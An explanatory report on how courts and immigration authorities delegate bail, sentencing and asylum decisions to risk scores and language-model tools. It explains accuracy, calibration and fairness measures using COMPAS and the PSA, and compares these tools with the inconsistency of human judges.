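# Limits on delegating judicial and immigration decisions to automated systems

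## What is delegated, and to what kind of system

Courts and immigration authorities use automated decision systems, meaning software whose output decides, or helps to decide, what an authority does to a person. Researchers have tried to predict reoffending with statistics for almost a century. By 2020, according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), judges in many countries were consulting risk scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentencing and probation. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. More recently, language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, have begun to summarise asylum interviews for British officials and draft rulings for some American judges.

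Much of the pressure to use automated systems comes from the volume of cases. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,200 cases waiting at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reported a British backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the number a year earlier. Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, has suggested that people might come to prefer justice from machines because it would be much quicker and cheaper. Software rarely takes over a whole decision, though, and which parts it can handle depends on what the decision involves.

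### The parts of a decision

Bail decisions determine whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. For American federal courts, the rules are in the United States Code chapter *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024). A judge first has to find facts: the charge, how strong the evidence looks, whether the defendant has missed court dates before, and whether they have work and family nearby. From these facts, the judge predicts whether the defendant will come back to court and whether they will endanger anyone in the meantime.

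The judge must then apply a legal standard. The judge may order detention until trial only after finding that no set of conditions "will reasonably assure" the defendant's appearance and other people's safety. If the ground is danger, the facts behind the finding need "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard of proof. For some serious charges, the law presumes that detention is necessary, and the defendant has to rebut the presumption. The judge has discretion over the rest. A judge who releases someone on conditions can choose from thirteen listed kinds, including curfews and drug treatment, plus a fourteenth item for anything else reasonably necessary, but must choose the least restrictive set that meets the standard. Congress did not define "reasonably assure" as a numerical probability, so judges could disagree about whether a 20% chance of a missed hearing is acceptable,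 and a better forecast would not settle that disagreement.

Sentencing has the same parts in different proportions. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, under an agreement that let the judge consider the dismissed ones. The judge therefore still had to decide what had happened, and he believed the prosecution. He also predicted that Loomis would reoffend, partly because a risk score placed him in the high range. The law capped the punishment at seventeen and a half years. The judge ruled out probation and imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, each split between prison and supervision. On appeal, the Wisconsin Supreme Court observed in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that sentencing has several purposes and that only some of them concern reoffending. Even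 with a perfect forecast of Loomis's conduct, the judge would still have had to decide what punishment Loomis deserved for what he had already done.

Less is usually at stake in a visitor visa decision. An officer checks the documents, judges whether the applicant will leave when the visa expires, and applies published rules, often without meeting the applicant.

Asylum, the protection a state gives a person who would face persecution if returned to their country, is harder, mostly because the facts are difficult to establish. People who flee seldom carry proof, so the main evidence is often the claimant's own account, and the official deciding the claim has to judge whether to believe it. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), published by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes how these officials, called caseworkers, work from interview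 transcripts that can run to fifty pages or more and from official notes on conditions in the country concerned.

The prediction also differs from the one in a bail hearing, because a caseworker must predict what someone else, perhaps a government or a militia, would do to the claimant, rather than what the claimant will do. The 1951 Refugee Convention sets the legal standard, which is a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Each part of that standard needs interpreting. A caseworker may have to decide, for example, whether repeated short arrests amount to persecution, or whether the person could live safely in another part of the country. Discretion plays a smaller role than in sentencing, although American officials may refuse asylum even to someone who meets the definition.

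### How much the software does

Authorities can delegate anything from a small part of this work to nearly all of it. When they delegate least, the software only sorts files. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* mentions one such system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which helps the Home Office rank and assess its immigration cases. Ranking a case does not decide it, but it can determine which file an official opens first.

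The next step is summarising evidence. Since April 2026 a Home Office tool has condensed asylum interview transcripts into short documents for caseworkers. Home Office minister Alex Norris stated in the written answer *Asylum* (2026) that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before they decide. The tool nevertheless does part of the fact-finding, because any summary involves selecting which facts to include. The campaign group Open Rights Group objects in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the tool can filter, reframe or omit facts relevant to the decision.

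Risk scoring delegates more, because the software contributes an assessment of the person. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures created in 2013, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to estimate whether, while awaiting trial, they will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for violence. It is free to use, its scoring rules are public, and more than 50 American jurisdictions have adopted it, according to Good Morning America.

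A score becomes a recommendation when someone attaches an outcome to it. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), the project that helps jurisdictions adopt the PSA, explains how in *How the PSA Works*. Local officials first draw up a Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches PSA scores to conditions of release. The judge then sees an estimate and a suggested response, and remains free to choose another. In drawing up the table, local officials make a value judgement about how much supervision a given risk deserves, before the defendant is arrested.

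The most automated systems make decisions alone. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of some employers' software, which rejects any applicant who lacks a minimum qualification without anyone looking at the application. None of the court or asylum tools described here decides alone. In criminal justice, a human adjudicator still makes the final decision, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment.

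### Four kinds of system

The type of software does not determine how much of the work it takes over, since a crude program can decide a case alone and a very sophisticated one may only fetch documents.

The oldest type of system follows fixed rules that people write and programmers translate into code. Government agencies use such software to decide eligibility for benefits, and in immigration work it suits checks such as whether a passport is still valid. Its great merit is that it applies the same rule in the same way every time. But programmers can misread a policy or fill its gaps with choices that nobody authorised them to make, and the software cannot take account of facts that its designers did not foresee. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes how an assessor, completing a form for a system that allotted home carers, recorded that an applicant had no foot problems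 because the applicant was an amputee.

To build a points-based score, researchers study past cases, identify the facts that tend to go with an outcome, and give each fact a weight. The PSA's score for missing court uses four facts: a pending charge, a previous conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years and an older missed hearing. The user adds the points, which can be done by hand, and converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. Arnold Ventures' researchers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, but APPR notes that they could use only about half. In the others, the data were incomplete or courts had detained the person, so nobody could observe whether that person would have come back to court.

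The score in Loomis's case came from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, a commercial tool that the company Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998 to help American agencies place and supervise offenders. It draws on criminal records, an interview and a long questionnaire, and it rates a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe gives the formula for the violence score, which amounts to this:

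risk = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Northpointe leaves out the values of the weights, the w's. The software then ranks the total against a reference group of offenders. A score of 4 means that about 60% of the group look riskier and 30% look less risky, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime. Age strongly affects the score. In one of the guide's examples, a man of 51 with five past arrests for violence or weapons scores only 3. If he were 25, and 16 at his first arrest, he would score 8.

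With machine-learned predictors, the computer searches the data for whatever pattern best predicts the outcome, instead of fitting a formula whose shape the researcher chose in advance. Pennsylvania's parole board has used one, a random forest, which combines the results of many branching sequences of questions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other advanced machine-learning tool in actual use for assessing criminal risk. They suggest that opacity may have deterred authorities, and they find mixed evidence that such methods predict crime any better than simpler ones. The inputs are few (age, criminal record, pending charges), which leaves little for a more advanced method to discover. A model trained on judges' past bail orders will imitate the judges, including their mistakes, while one trained on records of who returned to court estimates how defendants will behave.

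Language models learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to instructions. They can therefore be used to extract the facts from a transcript and apply the law to them, which risk scores did not do. According to Open Rights Group, both of the Home Office's asylum tools, the summariser and a search assistant for country information, run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Immigration judges in Britain may use Microsoft's Copilot to outline cases, list the disputed issues and fill in decision templates, but are instructed not to use it for analysis.

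In February 2026, half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County gained access to Learned Hand, an AI tool that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings (*AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The Michigan Supreme Court already uses it to review applications for permission to appeal, including in criminal cases. The Los Angeles contract includes plans to test it in criminal cases too (*California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, CalMatters, 2026).

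Court officials in Los Angeles compare the tool to a law clerk, and judges must review and edit each draft before adopting it. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, accepts the comparison but sees it as a reason for concern. He told the Los Angeles Times that an assistant's tentative view greatly influences a judge who has not yet formed one. If he is right, a draft ruling acts as a recommendation even if the court does not call it one.

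### Secrecy and complexity

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most criminal risk assessment instruments now deployed appear to use older, classical statistical methods of the kind behind the PSA and COMPAS. A common complaint is that nobody can tell how these systems reach their results. This is true of COMPAS for a commercial reason, since Northpointe treats the calculation as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose weights he could not see, and his expert witness testified that the court did not know which population the software had compared him with. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report. That allowed him to correct a wrong arrest count, but not to learn how much each arrest had added to his score.

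Outsiders have had little success working out the weights in COMPAS. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) attempted a partial reconstruction from Florida data. Their results suggested that the score falls with age along a curve, not the straight line implied by Northpointe's documentation, but only the company could confirm this. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether these were data errors, calculation errors or correct results. They accept that a firm has a reasonable claim to protect years of research, but argue that courts do not need the product because published models that use little more than age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending just as well and are simple enough for a judge to memorise.

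Publication would remove this sort of opacity. It would help much less with a random forest, and less still with a language model, because a defendant's lawyer could have every number inside such a system and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular result for their client.

Arguments about delegating decisions to any of these kinds of software come down to three questions. The first is whether the system is accurate enough. A court can at least check whether the defendants it released came back, but a ministry seldom learns what happened to the people it sent home. The second is whether accuracy would be enough. Even if a program made fewer mistakes about bail than any judge, a defendant whom it kept in jail might still want to know why, and want to put their side to someone with the power to change the order. The third is whether flaws in human decisions change the answer. Judges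 and caseworkers get tired, disagree about similar cases and sometimes give reasons that had little to do with the result, so they might also fail a test that the software fails.

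## What accuracy measures in decisions about liberty

Suppose a risk tool estimates that a defendant has a 12% chance of a new arrest for violence before trial. The estimate has no effect until officials choose the threshold at which the label changes from "low" to "high" risk and decide what should happen to people with each label. This defendant would be high risk under a 10% threshold, and the recommendation might be detention, but would be low risk and released under a 15% threshold.

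Judges may act on a risk label without knowing what probability it represents. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, *Machine Bias*, describes the case of Paul Zilly, who stole a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a deal. But COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, and the judge, James Babler, called the assessment "about as bad as it could be" and sent him to prison for two years. After the tool's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, Babler cut the term to eighteen months and said he would probably have given that much without the score. COMPAS ranks people against one another, so Babler could not have learned from the rating what share of people like Zilly go on to commit violence.

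### Raw accuracy

Accuracy, the share of outputs that match the true outcome, is nearly useless when the outcome is rare. If 50 of every 1,000 defendants will reoffend, a program that labels everyone low risk is right about the other 950. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, it is 95% accurate but finds none of the people the court is worried about. If another tool flags 110 people as high risk and 30 of them reoffend, it wrongly flags 80 people and misses 20 reoffenders. Those 100 mistakes make it 90% accurate, so it scores lower than the program that labels everyone low risk, even though it finds 30 reoffenders.

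ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and checked whether police had arrested the same people again within two years. By the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which cover 7,214 people, COMPAS classified about 65% of them correctly. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied their two-year limit to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, which inflated the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changes COMPAS's accuracy, but at the corrected rate, a program that predicted no new arrests would be right about 64% of the time.

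Three finer measures separate the kinds of mistake, and the invented tool above can illustrate them:

- The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway: 80 of 950, or about 8%.
- Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend: 30 of 110, or about 27%.

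A defendant who would not reoffend cares most about the false positive rate. A judge looking at a flag wants to know the PPV.

### Ranking and calibration

All three measures change when the threshold moves, so researchers who want to judge the tool itself usually report the area under the curve (AUC). *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) defines the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

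For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in the sixteen studies that had more than 500 participants and no involvement by the tool's developers. Smaller studies and studies by developers tended to report higher figures. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), a review of eleven studies, reports a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. If a tool with an AUC of 0.65 compares someone who had the predicted outcome with someone who did not, it ranks the wrong person as higher risk about one time in three.

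Researchers disagree about whether that is good. Desmarais and colleagues call the validity of pretrial tools "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call largely overlapping figures for sentencing tools "poor to moderate". Journalists and officials also use "accuracy" for several different measures. ProPublica reported that COMPAS was right 61% of the time, which is its PPV, and that a study by the makers of COMPAS had found an accuracy of 68%, which is a measure of ranking like the AUC. The 65% above is raw accuracy.

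The AUC also does not account for how common the outcome is. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates that if half of all defendants reoffend, a flag from a tool with an AUC of 0.70 is right about 70% of the time. If 3% do, it is right about 10% of the time, although the tool ranks people just as well. In most American jurisdictions, only 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial, the outcome courts fear most.

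Pollanen's argument depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. When the base rate is 3%, meaning that 3% of the group will be violent, a tool would have to be 32 times as likely to flag a person who will be violent as a person who will not for half of its flags to be right. Pollanen estimates that existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6. At a ratio of 4, about 11% of flags are right, so a court that detained everyone the tool flagged would detain nine people for each violent offence it prevented.

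The 3% comes only from defendants whom judges released, and those they kept in jail were probably more dangerous. Pollanen accepts this, but calculates that even a base rate of 6% would require a ratio of about 16. The same arithmetic applies to judges, since it doesn't depend on who or what makes the prediction. The problem is much smaller for common outcomes. Between 20% and 30% of defendants are arrested again, and tools can predict that far more reliably.

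A tool is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk reoffend. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed a legal right to calibrated decisions. A tool can rank people perfectly by risk and still be poorly calibrated, for example if all its scores are too high. Fazel and colleagues found that only two of 36 studies of sentencing tools reported calibration, both for Static-99, which estimates the risk of sexual reoffending. In one study, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, it predicted 1.3 times as many, though that excess could be due to chance.

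Calibration alone is not enough either. A program that gave every defendant the same 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated if 5% of them reoffended, but it would not help anyone decide whom to release. Statisticians can often fix bad calibration by rescaling the scores, but as Pollanen shows, rescaling leaves people in the same order, so it does not make the scores any better at separating reoffenders from the rest.

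### Choosing a threshold

Even a tool that ranks defendants well and is perfectly calibrated does not determine where to set the threshold for detention. Suppose a tool correctly gives 400 of 1,000 defendants a 5% risk of reoffending before trial, 300 a 15% risk, 200 a 30% risk and 100 a 50% risk. If the court released everyone, 175 would reoffend. The table shows the results of detaining everyone at or above a given risk.

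| Threshold | People in detention | Would have reoffended | Would not have reoffended | Reoffenders at liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 125 |
| 30% | 300 | 110 | 190 | 65 |
| 15% | 600 | 155 | 445 | 20 |

Every row uses the same tool. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% stops 60 more reoffenders and locks up 140 more people who would not have reoffended, a little over two for each reoffender. Lowering it again to 15% stops another 45 and locks up another 255, nearly six for each. In general, among defendants with a risk of t, a court detains (1 − t)/t people needlessly for each reoffender it stops. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many needless detentions to accept to prevent one crime. Someone who thinks a crime by a released defendant is four times as bad as a needless detention should set it at 20%, because at that risk the court detains four people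 needlessly for each reoffender.

Estimates of that ratio vary widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone else. Those ratios would put the threshold anywhere from about 28% down to 6% or lower. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, two legal scholars whose work Pollanen discusses, weighed harms against benefits and concluded that pretrial detention needs a risk well above 50%, which implies that a needless detention is worse than the crime it might have prevented. Some of the gap arises because the estimates do not all concern the same crimes or penalties. But much of it comes from how people weigh a stranger's safety against a defendant's months in jail and possible loss of a job or home, which no study of the tool can settle.

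Legal standards of proof are at best a rough guide to where a threshold should be set. In a survey of federal judges published in 1982, the average judge put "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75% certainty. If the law required 75% certainty that a defendant would be violent, hardly any flag from an existing tool would meet it. But federal bail law applies that standard only to the facts behind a finding of danger, so judges have to choose a threshold for the danger itself, usually without writing it down. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that the difference between strict and lenient judges partly reflects a preference for one kind of error over the other. Publishing the threshold at least lets people see the choice and object to it.

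### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

The most famous argument about these measures began with ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. ProPublica compared Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, with Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had shoplifted tools of about the same value and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Pairs like this prove little, because any tool with an AUC around 0.65 ranks many of them in the wrong order.

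In its county-wide analysis, ProPublica treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a flag. COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants who were not arrested again within two years, but only 23% of the white ones. Among defendants who were arrested again, it had given low scores to 48% of the white defendants and 28% of the black ones. Some critics thought the cut-off was too low, but the gap was even wider when the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above.

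In its *Response to ProPublica*, Equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias, relying on a different comparison. Among the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a flag meant about the same thing for both groups. Researchers call this predictive parity. COMPAS also came close to calibration across groups, since black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of new arrests.

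Both sides had calculated correctly. By the end of 2016, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four research teams working separately had found that both comparisons could hardly come out equal when the groups had different arrest rates. For example, suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

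| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 (base rate 50%) | 300 (base rate 30%) |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 300 | 180 |
| All people with a flag | 500 | 300 |
| People with a flag who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = about 17% |

The tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the people it flags reoffend at the same rate in each. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

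The general formula, which Chouldechova published in a slightly different form, is:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and TPR is the true positive rate. The reoffenders whom the tool flags make up TPR × p of the whole group. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so the wrong flags come to TPR × p × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate. In the example, TPR and PPV are the same for both groups, so TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV is 0.4 for each. Only p / (1 − p) differs, at 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B.

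In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting those into the formula, with the PPV and true positive rate for each race, gives the false positive rates of 45% and 23% that the reporters found. Barenstein's correction lowers the overall reoffending rate but has little effect on the error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that does not depend on any threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not reoffend. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Approximate versions of the conditions can hold only if one of those two cases is approximately true.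 The proof covers any way of assigning risk, so a panel of judges who gave each defendant a probability would face the same conflict.

Defenders of calibration argue that a difference in false positive rates is weak evidence of unfairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, takes this view, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that such differences need not mean that the tool has worse information about one group. Designers could equalise the rates by discarding information about black defendants until their scores were barely better than random. False positive rates also depend on whom police arrest. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in group A who would not reoffend, a rate of 40%. If police arrested another 500 people from group A for trivial offences, and none of them would reoffend or be flagged, the rate would fall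 to 20%, but the 200 people wrongly flagged would be no better off.

But people in group A who would not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher chance of being wrongly flagged than similar people in group B. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist, told ProPublica that one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. Flags were then right 69% of the time for black defendants and 59% of the time for white ones, because flagging a black defendant required stronger evidence of risk. Two people with the same estimated risk could therefore receive different labels because of their race, which many people would call discrimination.

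The mathematics does not settle this, but how the flag is used might. Where a flag can put someone in jail, there is a strong case for worrying about who is wrongly flagged. Where it leads to drug treatment or help with housing, an error does much less harm, and it seems more important that a flag mean the same thing for everyone.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Nearly all of these figures treat a new arrest as a new crime, but police arrest some innocent people and never catch many guilty ones. The studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed variously counted new arrests, charges, convictions and returns to prison. Most of the large American ones had records from only one state, so they counted anyone who committed a crime in another state as not having reoffended. ProPublica's general measure included offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. Researchers have no complete record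 of crimes to check these measures against. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) write in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes.

Police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so the gap between arrests and crimes varies. If it were the same everywhere, the scores would only be too low or too high. Suppose that in groups A and B above, 600 people out of 1,000 commit a new crime, and police catch 500 of them in group A but only 300 in group B. The arrest records then show base rates of 50% and 30%, although the two groups behave identically. A tool calibrated to those records would give group A higher scores, and it would pass the test that the company set for COMPAS. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a popular reading of the impossibility results,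 on which unequal error rates are just a by-product of different rates of rearrest. That reading is much less reassuring if policing partly causes the different rates.

Uneven policing also affects the data used in a risk score. Pollanen models a tool that counts ten markers of risk, such as past arrests, in two groups with the same 3% rate of violence. Each marker appears in 15% of the nonviolent people in the lightly policed group and 35% of those in the heavily policed one. Of the people the tool flags as likely to be violent, 64% in the lightly policed group will be, compared with only 11% in the heavily policed group. Pollanen chose these numbers for illustration, and the gap narrows somewhat if violent people in the heavily policed group also have more markers. Flags would still tend to be less reliable in that group, because records full of minor police contacts make harmless people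 look like dangerous ones.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that courts should stop treating fairness as a trade-off against accuracy. They adjusted a model trained on the COMPAS data until it labelled black defendants and everyone else high risk at nearly the same rate. Its accuracy fell by about 31% for black defendants and 5% for the rest. They argue that this is not a real loss, since the data reflect policing as well as conduct. They are right that the data are a poor measure of accuracy, but the same data therefore can't show that the adjusted model predicts crime better. When they checked both models against ProPublica's follow-up records, the adjusted model missed 3 reoffenders, down from 90, but wrongly flagged 421 people, up from 231. Wrong flags rose in both groups, and the people wrongly flagged would go to jail or lose a chance of parole even if the data are flawed.

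Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest putting more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missed court dates. Even those records may not show whether a defendant fled, forgot the date or could not get time off work.

### Asylum and the missing outcome

Asylum authorities usually have no outcome to check their decisions against. If they grant protection, nobody finds out what would have happened to the claimant at home. If they refuse and send the claimant back, they seldom learn whether the claimant was harmed. Wrong refusals do the worst damage and are the hardest to detect, because the people who could report them may be in prison, in hiding or dead.

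Even a complete record of what happened to returned claimants would not show which refusals had been wrong. A fear of persecution can be well founded, as the law requires, even if the danger never materialises. In 1987 the US Supreme Court reasoned that a one-in-ten chance of persecution could be enough. If ten people each face that chance and the authority sends all of them home, about nine will probably come to no harm, but all ten should have received protection. This threshold is far lower than most people would accept for jailing a defendant, and it reflects a legal judgment that wrongly refusing protection is worse than wrongly granting it.

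The official has to interpret the law as well as make predictions. Suppose everyone agrees that a man will be safe at home as long as he never mentions his religion. Whether being forced to keep silent about it for life amounts to persecution depends on what the Refugee Convention protects, and following him for ten years would not answer that question.

Researchers who want to predict asylum outcomes have mostly used past decisions as a substitute for the correct outcomes. *ImmigrationReason* (2026), a dataset of American immigration appeals, lists work of this kind going back to 2017. A more recent example, *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), models the chance that a claim would succeed before different American immigration judges. The model uses facts such as the applicant's nationality, language and filing date, and characteristics of the judge such as the year of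 appointment. The outcome is whether the judge granted asylum, and the data include decisions that one side later appealed. This is a sensible way to find out how much a claimant's chances depend on the judge, which is the study's purpose, but it cannot show which judge was right when two disagree.

A model that predicts asylum decisions well might be a poor guide to who needs protection. In a hypothetical court, two judges each receive half the claims, assigned at random so that both get the same mix. One grants 90% and the other 10%. A program given only the judge's name could predict the result with 90% accuracy. But if every claim has a right answer, at least 40% of the court's decisions must be wrong. Both judges receive the same share of valid claims, so the 80-point gap between their grant rates means their error rates add up to at least 80%, an average of 40% each.

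*The Judge Variable* (2025) describes research that found very large differences in grant rates depending on the judge, the date and the court's location. The researchers then picked six judges, three who granted often and three who granted rarely or never. If their model had been learning the judges' habits more than the substance of the claims, it should do better on those judges' cases, where habits were strongest. An authority that trained a model on some of its past decisions and tested it on others would have trouble telling whether the model had learned the judges' habits or the substance of the claims.

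Appeal outcomes are an imperfect standard for judging whether a first decision was correct, even though a more senior body has examined it. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) uses AI to read tens of thousands of Canadian refugee decisions, following claims through the first hearing, the Refugee Appeal Division and the Federal Court. But the study could cover only published decisions, and the three bodies do not ask the same question. The Federal Court normally asks whether the decision was reasonable, so it can uphold a refusal that its own judges would not have made. A claimant can also win an appeal because of new evidence or worsening conditions at home, even if the first official made no mistake on the evidence available. Other claimants never appeal because they run out of money or miss the deadline. If researchers treat every refusal that was not overturned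 as correct, they count those claimants as people who did not need protection.

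## Machine predictions compared with judges' decisions

Whether a risk tool's errors are tolerable in decisions to jail defendants depends partly on how many errors a judge would make without it. Even if a tool ranks two defendants in the wrong order about one time in three, a court that doesn't use it still needs a forecast, and the judge has to make it, often in a hearing that lasts a few minutes. Researchers have shown many times that judges are inconsistent. Showing that a machine would do better is much harder, and studies comparing the two have reached conflicting results.

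### How much depends on the judge

The outcome of an asylum claim can depend heavily on which judge hears it. American immigration courts assign cases to balance the workload, without regard to the merits, so over several years the judges in one building should receive claims of about the same strength. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined about 140,000 decisions that 225 immigration judges made between 2000 and 2004. In the Miami court, a Colombian had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Any group of two dozen judges will include some who are unusually strict or generous, so these extremes exaggerate the problem. But half of the Miami judges had a grant rate for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. If that average had been 30%, for example, half of them would have had rates under 15%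 or over 45%.

As in the hypothetical court with two judges, the 83-point gap between the two Miami judges at the extremes means that their error rates add up to at least 83%, but it doesn't show which judge made most of the errors. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that a judge far from the average may be the one deciding fairly, and that the average itself may be wrong.

The study also covered asylum officers, who consider many claims before any judge does. In one regional office, only one officer in eleven had a grant rate that differed by more than 50% from the office's average for the main countries that refugees come from. For Indian claims, however, 15 of the 39 officers differed from the average by that much, and their grant rates ranged from 3% to 88%. The researchers suggest that the officers may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how much fraud there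 was among Indian applicants. The government could investigate these factual questions once and settle them for everyone.

Immigration judges continued to differ in their asylum decisions after 2007. TRAC, a research group that analyses American government records, found that these differences grew between 2010 and 2016 in 12 of the 16 immigration courts it studied. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017) reported that they remained large a year later. According to the Star Tribune, one judge at the Fort Snelling court in Minnesota approved 60% of asylum cases over five years, while a colleague approved 11%. TRAC's later *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* found a relatively small gap between the strictest and most generous judges in Miami and Houston. A small gap does not necessarily help claimants, because it can mean that all the judges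 refuse nearly everyone.

In Switzerland, panels of three judges decide many asylum appeals and publish a single ruling without revealing who voted which way. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, studied 1,739 appeals from 2007. A computer program chose the judges for each appeal, mainly by language and workload, so the same judges sat in many different combinations, which let the researchers estimate how each judge leaned. They estimated that, deciding comparable appeals alone, the strictest judge would have granted 4.6% and the most lenient 34.7%. Parliament elects these judges, usually with the backing of a party. Judges from the left-wing Social Democrats would have granted about 20% on average, and those from the right-wing Swiss People's Party about 5%.

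Three-judge panels reduced the effect, although the presiding judge, who writes the first draft, seems to have decided the outcome alone in about 45% of cases. Hangartner and colleagues estimate that at least 8.4% of the appeals would have ended differently before another panel. That figure assumes that the judges agree on which appeals are stronger and differ only on how strong an appeal must be to succeed. If they also disagree about which are stronger, the estimate rises to 26.9%. The researchers think the true share is closer to 8.4%.

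In *How regional attitudes towards immigration shape the chance to obtain asylum*, Gundacker, Kosyakova and Schneider (2025) found that regional political biases in Germany affected a claimant's chance of protection. They could not confirm that heavy workloads or gaps in officials' knowledge explained the link.

### Other human errors

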